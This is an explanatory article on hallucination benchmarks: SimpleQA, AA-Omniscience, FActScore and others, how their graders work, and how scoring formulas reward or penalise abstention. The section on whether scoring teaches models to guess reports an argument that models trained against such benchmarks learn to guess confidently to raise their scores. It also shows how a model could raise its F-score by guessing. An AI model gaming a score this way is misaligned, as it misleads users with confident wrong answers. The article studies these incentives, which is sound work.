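# Measuring hallucination in question answering: how answers are verified, and how answers to a different question are scored

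## What counts as a hallucination when a model answers a question?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It will answer questions on almost any subject, but some of its answers are false and read just like the true ones. Researchers call this problem hallucination. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as "false outputs or answers that are not substantiated by evidence". In this narrow sense, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

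Many researchers use the word more broadly. They measure how often models hallucinate with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a procedure for scoring the responses. The procedure has to check both whether a response is true and whether it answers the question, because a model can reply with an accurate statement about something else. Some researchers call such a reply a hallucination and others call it a different kind of failure, so they can report quite different hallucination rates for the same responses.

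### One question and four answers

SimpleQA, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, consists of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single, indisputable answer. One question they use to explain their scoring is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The reference answer, meaning the one that the benchmark's makers consider correct, is Wout Weghorst. A grader, which can be a person or another language model, compares each response with the reference answer and assigns a verdict.

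The quarter-final ended 2–2, and Argentina won on penalties. Nahuel Molina opened the scoring for Argentina. According to Sky Sports' *Netherlands vs Argentina* (2022), Weghorst scored both Dutch goals, the first with a header and the second from a rehearsed free kick deep in stoppage time. Strictly, only the header came from open play, but the answer is the same whether or not the free kick counts. Virgil van Dijk, the Dutch captain, did not score, and the Argentine goalkeeper saved his penalty in the shootout.

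Suppose four models receive the question. The first replies "Wout Weghorst". The second replies "Virgil van Dijk", which is false. The third replies "I don't know", which is an abstention, a response that declines to answer or professes ignorance. The fourth replies "Nahuel Molina scored Argentina's first goal", which is true. Wei and colleagues include the van Dijk reply and an "I don't know" among their sample responses, but not the sentence about Molina.

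Each requirement that a question places on its answer is a condition. This question has four: the person must be Dutch, must have scored, must have done so from open play, and must have done it in this particular match. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, use nearly the same unit, which they call an "intent constraint". Molina scored from open play in the right match, but he is Argentine, so the Molina reply drops the condition that the person be Dutch. That makes it an answer to a different question, meaning a response, true or false, that drops, changes or adds a condition of the question asked. Hao and colleagues use the term "intent hallucination" for responses that omit or misinterpret part of a query, whether or not their facts are right. The van Dijk reply answers the question as asked, but incorrectly.

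### Agreement with the world and agreement with a text

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on what it is compared with, and researchers have changed that standard over time. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models became more capable and began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to cover statements that contradict the facts.

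*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) keeps both standards, calling them factuality and faithfulness. Factuality is agreement with the world, so a factuality hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts or asserts something that nobody can verify. Faithfulness is primarily agreement with a supplied text, but the survey also applies it to the user's instructions and the response's internal consistency.

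An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a user pastes in a garbled match report that credits both Dutch goals to another forward, Luuk de Jong, and asks for an answer based on the report. "Luuk de Jong" is then faithful but false, while "Wout Weghorst" is true but unfaithful. Liu and colleagues give another example, in which a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might see nothing wrong with it.

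Their remedy is to make the designers of a benchmark declare the standard in advance. The designers name a reference world (a document, a database, the public record of a football match), state how much of it the model can see, and fix a rule for which source wins when two disagree. They then break each response into atomic claims, short statements that carry one piece of information and that a checker can therefore judge alone. Write *x* for the question, *y* for the response and *C(y)* for the claims in it. A truth function *T* marks every claim as true, false or unknown under the declared standard, and

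*y* hallucinates if and only if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*.

An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim. For example, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature might reply that Haruki Murakami won it for his novels of alienation and surrealism. Murakami's novels do have those themes, but Jon Fosse won the prize, so the answer is a hallucination.

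Researchers disagree about whether claims marked "unknown" are hallucinations. Liu and colleagues do not want a claim to count as a hallucination merely because nobody can evaluate it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the rule clear and workable, though they concede that some of it, such as an idea for a research paper, is harmless. A prompt for graders in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) is closer to Liu and colleagues' position. Under that prompt, content that is merely absent from the reference answer does not contradict it, and a "wrong-but-vague" answer is not a hallucination.

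*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines hallucination without reference to real-world facts, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. Under this definition, a model that repeats an error from its training data has made a factual mistake but has not hallucinated. Bang and colleagues argue that facts change and people dispute them, whereas the training data and the input give a fixed point of comparison for each model. They add that the two problems need different solutions, since teaching a model to refuse when unsure reduces hallucination but adds nothing to its knowledge. The distinction is sensible for people who build models but harder for outsiders to apply, because the training data are seldom open to inspection. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have learned from it. The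 distinction also does little for the person who wanted to know who scored, because a false name is equally useless to them wherever it came from.

### Conflict with facts, with context and with the input

Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinations by what the response contradicts. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge about the world. Their example is a model that gives the wrong mother for Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier. For example, a reply about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins with Adam Silver and then switches to Stern, his predecessor. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied, as when a user asks for a summary of a note about a friend called Hill and the model writes about Lucas.

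The two surveys use "context" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean the model's own earlier output. Huang and colleagues use "context inconsistency" for a conflict with material from the user, which Zhang and colleagues would classify as a conflict with the input.

If an answer to a different question counts as a hallucination, it fits best in the input category. A user's input usually has two parts, material to work on and an instruction about what to do with it. Zhang and colleagues write that a conflict with the instruction typically reflects a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" The model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but they class it as a faithfulness hallucination. The survey *Reliable and Responsible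 Foundation Models* (2026) also puts conflicts with instructions under faithfulness, and *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, labels a response that misinterprets the question as a faithfulness hallucination.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had human annotators apply the three-way division to 800 exchanges from chats that people had held with language models between April and August 2023. The annotators found hallucinations in 251 exchanges: 157 conflicts with facts, 85 with the input and 9 with context. In one of the input conflicts, the user asks how to make amphetamine and the model replies with a short description of the drug. In explaining the label, the annotators did not dispute the description but objected that the user had asked for something else. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so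 these proportions are no guide to current systems. The annotators also agreed only moderately on whether an exchange contained a hallucination at all (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The meaning of "input conflict" can vary even within a single study. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies the three categories to health questions. In its example of an input conflict, someone asks what damage hydrogen peroxide drops would do in a broken ear drum, and the reply warns that hydrogen peroxide is dangerous but doesn't mention the ear drum. The stated fault is that the reply fails to answer the question correctly. But in the study's prompt for models acting as detectors, an input conflict is a departure "from the correct answer". Under that wording any wrong answer qualifies, including "Virgil van Dijk", which doesn't conflict with anything in the user's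 question.

Other researchers, surprisingly including Zhang and colleagues, do not count true but useless answers as hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of answering "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of a European country". They call this ambiguity rather than hallucination, because the reply is not incorrect but does not give the user what they need. They do count a reply that misunderstands the user as a hallucination, but a grader who sees only the text will often struggle to tell whether a reply misunderstood the user or merely failed to help.

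Liu and colleagues use a clearer definition, under which a hallucination must include a false claim. They class an answer that is factually correct but ignores the goal as an instruction-following error. They separate the two partly because they need different fixes. Access to match reports will help if the model lacks information about who scored, but may not help if the error came from overlooking the word "Dutch" in the question.

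Even this distinction depends on how much one reads into a response. If a model answers the football question with only "Nahuel Molina", it implies that Molina is the Dutch player who scored, which is false. The full sentence "Nahuel Molina scored Argentina's first goal" does not state this, though a hurried reader might infer it. Liu and colleagues count implied claims as well as stated ones, and they let each benchmark's designers decide how to extract them. The same mistake can therefore count as a hallucination or not, depending on how the reply is phrased and how its claims are extracted.

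### Truth, responsiveness and confidence

Much of this disagreement arises because the word "hallucination" combines truth, responsiveness and confidence, which are separate properties. Truth is a property of the statement alone. A reply is responsive if it addresses what the user asked, including all the question's conditions, even if the answer is wrong. Confidence is how certain the reply sounds.

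| Response | Is the statement true? | Does it address the question asked? | Does it express doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | No | Yes | No |
| "I don't know" | It makes no claim about the match | No | Yes |
| "Nahuel Molina scored Argentina's first goal" | Yes | No | No |

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word "hallucination" for confident incorrect responses, a definition used by only 35% of the papers in their audit. They argue that a flat assertion, unlike an admission of doubt, doesn't warn the reader to check the answer. They treat a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty, which includes both abstentions and hedged guesses. "Maybe van Dijk, but I am not sure" is therefore not a hallucination under their definition, even though it offers a name and so isn't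 an abstention. They define "incorrect" as failing to match the reference answer, so a confident true statement about the wrong player would count as a hallucination, just as a confident falsehood would.

How sure a model sounds is a poor guide to how often it is right. In 2024, Wei and colleagues asked several models to attach a percentage to each answer. If these percentages were accurate, three quarters of the answers marked 75% would be correct. The models consistently overstated their confidence.

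Models with similar hallucination rates can differ greatly in how often they refuse to answer and how often they answer correctly. On a test of short factual questions, Bang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, gave a wrong answer to 45% of the questions it did not refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Meta, the figure was 48%. But GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and the Llama model refused 83%, so GPT-4o answered 53% of all the questions correctly and the Llama model 9%.

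The hallucination rate reported by Ren and colleagues also depends on whether the definition includes responsiveness. Their overall rate is 31.4% of exchanges, but it would be about 21% without input conflicts. The difference of about ten percentage points does not measure how often models gave true answers to different questions, because the input-conflict category also includes conflicts with material that the user supplied. Each exchange is also assigned only one category, so a response in this one may contain false statements as well.

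## How is a short answer graded against a reference answer?

Short factual questions are the easiest to grade because the grader can compare the response with a reference answer instead of researching every statement in it. The comparison is fair only if the reference answer is the only correct one and the grader can recognise it in any wording. Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA, the benchmark with the Dutch goalscorer question, around these requirements, and later benchmarks have borrowed much of its procedure.

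### Writing questions with a single answer

Human annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote each question and its answer and supplied a link to a web page that supported the answer. Each question had to specify the kind of answer required. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the trainer had to ask "which city" or "which company". The answer also could not change over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season.

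The trainer next read four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. This makes SimpleQA hard by design, so a model's error rate on it doesn't estimate its error rate on ordinary questions. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

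To estimate how many faults remained in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 questions drawn at random. The model grader marked 944 answers right and 56 wrong, and the researchers read all 56. In 15 cases the grader had made a mistake and the trainer was right. In 13 the trainer had given an incomplete answer or contradicted the source they cited. The remaining 28 exposed problems with the questions, so the researchers estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. A model would have to reproduce some of the dataset's mistakes to get a perfect score. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce went on show at the Pacific National Exhibition, which happened in both 2014 and 2015.

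### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

The grader is a version of ChatGPT given a long prompt with many worked examples, and it returns one of three grades. A correct response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. A response that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it is graded as not attempted, which can include a true statement that answers a different question as well as an abstention.

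The main example in the prompt is a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. "Malia" alone is graded "incorrect" because it presents an incomplete list as the answer. But if a model replies that Obama has two children, that one is Malia and that it is unsure about the other, the response is graded "not attempted". Hedging does not change the grade of a complete answer. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is graded "correct", and a cautious suggestion that a child may be named James is graded "incorrect".

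Wei and colleagues read 100 responses with each grade and disagreed with the grader on only 2 of the 300. Mistakes were more common among the third trainer's "incorrect" verdicts, 15 of 56, because the trainer made far fewer errors than the models of 2024. The trainer was right on about 959 questions, and the grader wrongly rejected 15 of those answers, or 1.6%. With the models, a few mistaken rejections were easy to miss among the many deserved ones. As models improve, they give fewer wrong answers, but the grader's mistaken rejections do not become rarer, so they make up a growing share of the errors a benchmark reports.

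### Ranges for numbers and a rule for hedges

To make *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They found that SimpleQA was partly wrong and also repetitive, with 119 questions asking when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They allowed only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, and balanced the topics and types of answer. They then corrected or removed questions with conflicting sources. Cleaning made the benchmark easier, so they discarded questions that all the leading models they checked could answer.

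They kept the three grades but rewrote parts of the grader's prompt. To find its weak points, they had the original grader assess the same responses ten times, with its output made more random, and then read the responses on which its verdicts varied most. Many of these were long replies with extra information, approximate numbers or soft refusals.

SimpleQA required numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. In the new version, the reference answer includes an acceptable range. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions and agencies in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and any number from 8,199 to 8,365 is accepted, so 8,333 is now graded correct instead of incorrect. Counts up to 50 must still be exact. The usual margin is about 1% for quantities up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones.

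Adding the ranges raised the main score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Some of the ranges are odd. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but a reply can be off by more than 100,000 and still be graded correct.

The second change requires a response that names several candidates to commit to one, which the grader then judges. If it never commits, it counts as not attempted. For example, under the original prompt, the reply "It was either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst, I'm not sure which" is incorrect because one of the two names contradicts the reference answer. Under the new prompt, it is not attempted. Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent models from gaining by listing guesses. Their rule achieves this, but it is also more lenient than the old one, since listing candidates without choosing no longer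 counts as a wrong answer.

The models answered the questions without access to search. With search, they answered almost every question correctly, so the benchmark measures what a model remembers from training rather than how well it can look things up.

### When does a guess pay?

A leaderboard needs a single number, and three grades do not supply one. Suppose a model attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right. Wei and colleagues calculate the share of all questions it answered correctly, *c/n*, and the share of its attempts that were correct, *c/a*. They combine the two in an F-score, which is their harmonic mean:

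*F* = 2 / (*n/c* + *a/c*) = 2*c* / (*n* + *a*).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a model cannot score well by answering only the handful of questions it is sure of. It also cannot do so by attempting everything and getting most of it wrong. But the formula still favours guessing. Imagine that the model has declined a question and that its best guess has a probability *q* of being right. Making the guess raises *a* by one for certain and *c* by one with probability *q*, so the expected score becomes

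2(*c* + *q*) / (*n* + *a* + 1).

This is higher than the old score whenever *q* > *c*/(*n* + *a*), which is *F*/2. For example, a model with an F-score of 30% gains on average from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right. Since *F* cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 50%. Wei and colleagues give a weaker version of this result, that a guess always raises the expected score if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

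They also describe a score without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an unattempted question earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *p* points. The expected gain from a guess is *q* − *p*(1 − *q*), which is positive only if

*q* > *p* / (1 + *p*).

If *p*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. If *p* is 9, the threshold is 90%, and none of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 would have scored above zero. Choosing *p* is difficult, and they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. It should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one, which differs between a pub quiz and a question about drug doses.

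The choice can reverse a ranking. Haas and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on SimpleQA Verified in 2025. The table gives their results as percentages. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the accuracy and attempt rates, and the last row applies a penalty of 1.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34.4 | 19.2 |
| Wrong | 62.6 | 16.3 |
| Not attempted | 3.0 | 64.5 |
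| Correct among attempted | 35.5 | 54.1 |
| F-score | 34.9 | 28.3 |
| Correct minus wrong | −28.2 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude Opus 4, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Claude Opus 4 scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about a third of the credit for a right one.

Claude Opus 4's F-score would also have risen, from 28.3 to 32.1, if it had guessed on every question it declined and been right one time in five. Its wrong answers would have increased from 16% to 68% of all questions.

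### Does the scoring teach models to guess?

Adam Kalai had pointed out the F-score's weakness to Wei and colleagues. In 2025, he and his colleagues argued more broadly that hallucination persists partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks report only the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. The later stages of training then reinforce overconfidence. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) summarises this argument and builds on it.

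The arithmetic is sound, and the F-score shows that it applies even to a benchmark designed with abstention in mind. That scoring explains why models behave as they do is harder to show. Developers compete on the same leaderboards, yet their models differ widely in how often they attempt a question. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o attempted 97% of the questions, while GPT-5 Mini, from the same company, attempted 40%. Incentives that both models share cannot explain that difference, so developers evidently have some freedom to train for caution.

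Jackson and colleagues told 36 models to answer only if confident, and explained that abstaining was better than being wrong. Even so, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Training may have made the models guess even when instructed not to, or they may have been unable to tell which of their answers were wrong.

Penalties for wrong answers also have a weakness, because a model that knows nothing can avoid them by declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored zero on their test and ranked fourth. They consider this a minor problem in practice because the most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions.

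Another objection is that guessing is often useful. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company where Jackson and colleagues work, agrees for tasks such as coding a new feature, where an attempt may be worth making even if it fails. But it says a model should never make up facts.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, AA-Omniscience, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer from memory, and a grading model assigns one of four grades. One of these, "partially correct", is for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million British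 thermal units per short ton. The answer "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

With *w* for the number of wrong answers, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *n*

hallucination rate = *w* / (*n* − *c*).

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, is the penalty score with *p* set to 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It therefore estimates how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. This is useful to someone building a system that runs a web search whenever the model abstains, but it is easy to misread the rate as the share of a model's answers that are false.

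A model can have a much lower hallucination rate than another and still get a similar share of its answers wrong. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Anthropic's smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Of every hundred questions, GPT-5 failed to answer 61 correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of those, which makes about 49 wrong answers and 39 right ones. Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones. Leaving partial answers aside, 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong, so Haiku gave fewer wrong answers only because it answered fewer questions.

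Artificial Analysis has since replaced the benchmark with a harder version. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and fixed others that were ambiguous or wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, now grades the answers. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

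In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, is third at 8%. On the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis at one point listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model with low accuracy can still get a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

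Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two scores. If 79 answers in a hundred are right and the net score is 67, about 12 are wrong. Those 12 are among the 21 questions it did not get right, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. But of its answers graded right or wrong, only about 13% are wrong. A hypothetical weaker model with 20 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 72 abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 10%, but 29% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

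The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one that it had previously declined. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but it would miss 20 questions instead of 21, so its rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

This affects the Intelligence Index, the weighted average of nine evaluations that the company uses to rank models overall. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in the Index, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. For a model this accurate, giving the additional right answer instead of abstaining would add 0.10 points to the Index through accuracy but subtract about 0.14 through the hallucination rate, lowering the model's score by about 0.04.

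Something similar happened between two earlier models on the original version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers increased only from about 22 to about 24 per hundred questions, and right answers increased by the same amount, so the two models had the same net score.

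### How reliable are the graders?

These figures are accurate only if the grades are right. Many researchers, especially those who need to label thousands of answers, have used cheaper methods than a language model. The strictest is exact match, which accepts a response only if it is the same as a reference answer. ROUGE-L, which was designed for summaries, is looser. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts and scores the overlap from 0 to 1. Researchers commonly label any response that scores below 0.3 a hallucination.

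When reference answers are short, this rule mostly measures the length of the response. If the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", a response of *m* words that includes the name has a ROUGE-L score of 4/(*m* + 2), which falls below 0.3 once the response reaches twelve words. A correct answer in a full sentence can therefore be counted as a hallucination. The rule can also accept wrong answers. If the reference answer is "October 23, 2018", the response "October 23, 2017" matches two of the three words and passes easily.

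*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with a language model as grader. Three people assessed each of 200 answers from a Mistral model, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of the language model's. Both rates of agreement would probably be higher in an ordinary sample, which would contain fewer disputed answers. The study also counted refusals as wrong, which SimpleQA does not.

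Inaccurate labels can make a poor hallucination detector look good. Researchers use the labels to test these detectors, which try to identify false answers without seeing the reference. One simple detector flags answers to which the model assigned a low probability. Janiak and colleagues measured how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On one set of questions, it scored 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with labels from a language model. They report this as a 45.9% drop, but they divide by the lower score. Relative to the higher score, the drop is about 31%, which is still most of the way down to chance. They also found that answer length alone worked about as well as some sophisticated detectors.

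Language models make better graders, but their accuracy is limited by the reference answers they are given. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined answers from five older systems to questions from two widely used datasets. They estimated that about 30% of the answers that the reference-based labels marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Lists of acceptable answers leave out valid alternatives and go out of date. SimpleQA was designed to avoid this by including only questions with a single answer that doesn't change over time, so the problem should be smaller there. Researchers still use the older datasets, which had less strict rules.

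Grading errors can also affect which answers a system withholds. Developers sometimes use graded answers to set the rule for converting a model's stated confidence into a probability, and then withhold answers that fall below a threshold. In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, exact match rejected 42% of the correct answers and led to conversion rules that were much too cautious. With a threshold of 80%, the system withheld 57 more correct answers per hundred than it would have using the model's stated confidence directly, and only 8 more wrong ones. In a second set of questions, the overall difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

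Their alternative is a grader called FactForm. For each question, a language model searches Wikipedia and writes a short note of the relevant facts. It does not see the response being graded, so the response cannot influence which evidence it finds. A model then fills in a fixed form that records whether the response commits to an answer, how that answer relates to the reference, whether the note supports it, the model's own judgment, and whether the response contains a false statement about what was asked.

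A program converts the form into a score between 0 and 1. An answer that matches the reference normally scores 1, and the note determines the score in most other cases. If an answer differs from the reference and the note doesn't cover it, it scores only 0.75 if the model itself judges it correct, and 0.5 if the model is unsure.

Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers, of which people labelled 400. They averaged two kinds of error, the credit given to wrong answers and the credit withheld from right ones. FactForm's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight conventional graders. That grader was a language model that gave a yes-or-no verdict from the reference answers alone.

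The gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. FactForm gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, while the yes-or-no grader gave them 0.027. A developer who mainly wants to avoid approving false answers would do better with the yes-or-no grader.

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark score may not apply to the system that people use. Benchmark makers usually send questions through an API, a connection that lets one program call another, while most people type into a chatbot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both ways and graded the responses in the same way. In their results from September 2026, which cover nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Adding the chatbots' hidden instructions,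 as far as they were publicly known, did not eliminate the difference. The companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model each chatbot uses, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves.

The ranking of the systems also changed, more on some benchmarks than on others. On a sample of 200 AA-Omniscience questions, where accuracy ranged from about 12% to 63%, both routes gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical). On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test on which every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11.

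## How is a long answer checked claim by claim?

A request such as "Tell me about the Netherlands' match against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup" has no single reference answer, since many paragraphs would satisfy it. A paragraph can also be right on some points and wrong on others. Researchers therefore split a long answer into atomic claims, check each claim against a source and report the share that the source supports, which is called factual precision.

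### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a model replies: "The quarter-final ended 2–2. Wout Weghorst, the Dutch captain, scored both of his team's goals, the second from a rehearsed free kick. It was the cleverest goal of the tournament." A full pipeline processes this answer in six stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The whole reply | Five claims: the quarter-final ended 2–2; Weghorst was the Dutch captain; he scored both Dutch goals; the second came from a rehearsed free kick; it was the cleverest goal of the tournament |
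| Rewriting | Each claim, with the reply around it | Claims that stand alone, such as "Wout Weghorst captained the Netherlands against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup quarter-final" |
| Filtering | Five claims | Four claims, because "cleverest" is an opinion |
| Retrieval | One claim, turned into a search query | Passages from match reports |
| Judgment | One claim and its passages | "Supported" or "not supported" |
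| Scoring | Four verdicts | Three supported out of four, or 75% |

The verifier, usually a language model, rejects the claim about the captain because Virgil van Dijk was captain. It is given one claim at a time, so claims are first rewritten to make sense on their own. Without the rewriting, a search for "the second came from a rehearsed free kick" could return a report of almost any match.

Many systems merge, skip or reorder these stages. A system can complete every stage without using the question, so an accurate paragraph about a different match would also score 100% unless the designers add a relevance check.

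### FActScore

The method goes back to *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which used a finer unit than the sentence. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Labelling such a sentence true or false hides this mix, and annotators disagree about when a label like "partly supported" applies.

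Write *A(y)* for the list of atomic claims in a response *y*, and *S* for the chosen source. The score of one response is

*f(y)* = (number of claims in *A(y)* that *S* supports) / (number of claims in *A(y)*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over all its responses except abstentions. Each response counts equally, however long it is. If a model gets 5 of 10 claims right in one response and 36 of 40 in another, its FActScore is 70%, although 82% of its claims are right.

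Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict or repeat itself. The second assumption is a simplification. In the reply about the quarter-final, naming the wrong captain counts as much as getting the match score wrong.

They tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these fit the assumptions reasonably well. A person's nationality or date of birth is seldom a matter of opinion, and Wikipedia is fairly consistent about people. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. They used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to draft a list of the claims in each response, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported, not supported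 or irrelevant to the request.

The work cost about $4 per response. Two people labelled a tenth of the data independently, and they agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems were less accurate towards the end of a biography than at the start, an effect that cannot be measured with a benchmark of short answers.

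A claim can be labeled "not supported" without being false. The researchers examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, and in 7 of them the annotators had to read the entire Wikipedia page to find a problem. Often the page had no mention of something that would be expected there if true, such as an actor's donations to charity.

To avoid the cost of human checking, they built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model judge each claim. Its estimates of a system's overall score had an error below 2%, though an average can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, since opposite mistakes cancel out. They used it on 6,500 responses from 13 models, which would have cost about $26,000 to check with human annotators.

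FActScore doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A model that responds to the request about the match with only "The quarter-final ended 2–2" has a factual precision of 100%. A model can also raise its score by declining to write about obscure people, because the average excludes abstentions. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests for biographies. Min and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left measuring omitted facts to future work.

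### SAFE, VeriScore and VeriFastScore

Wikipedia has little information on many subjects, so designers of later systems turned to web search. The best known of these systems is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, released in 2024 with a set of prompts called LongFact. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE first extracts self-contained claims from the answer. For each claim, a language model writes a Google query, reads the returned snippets, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

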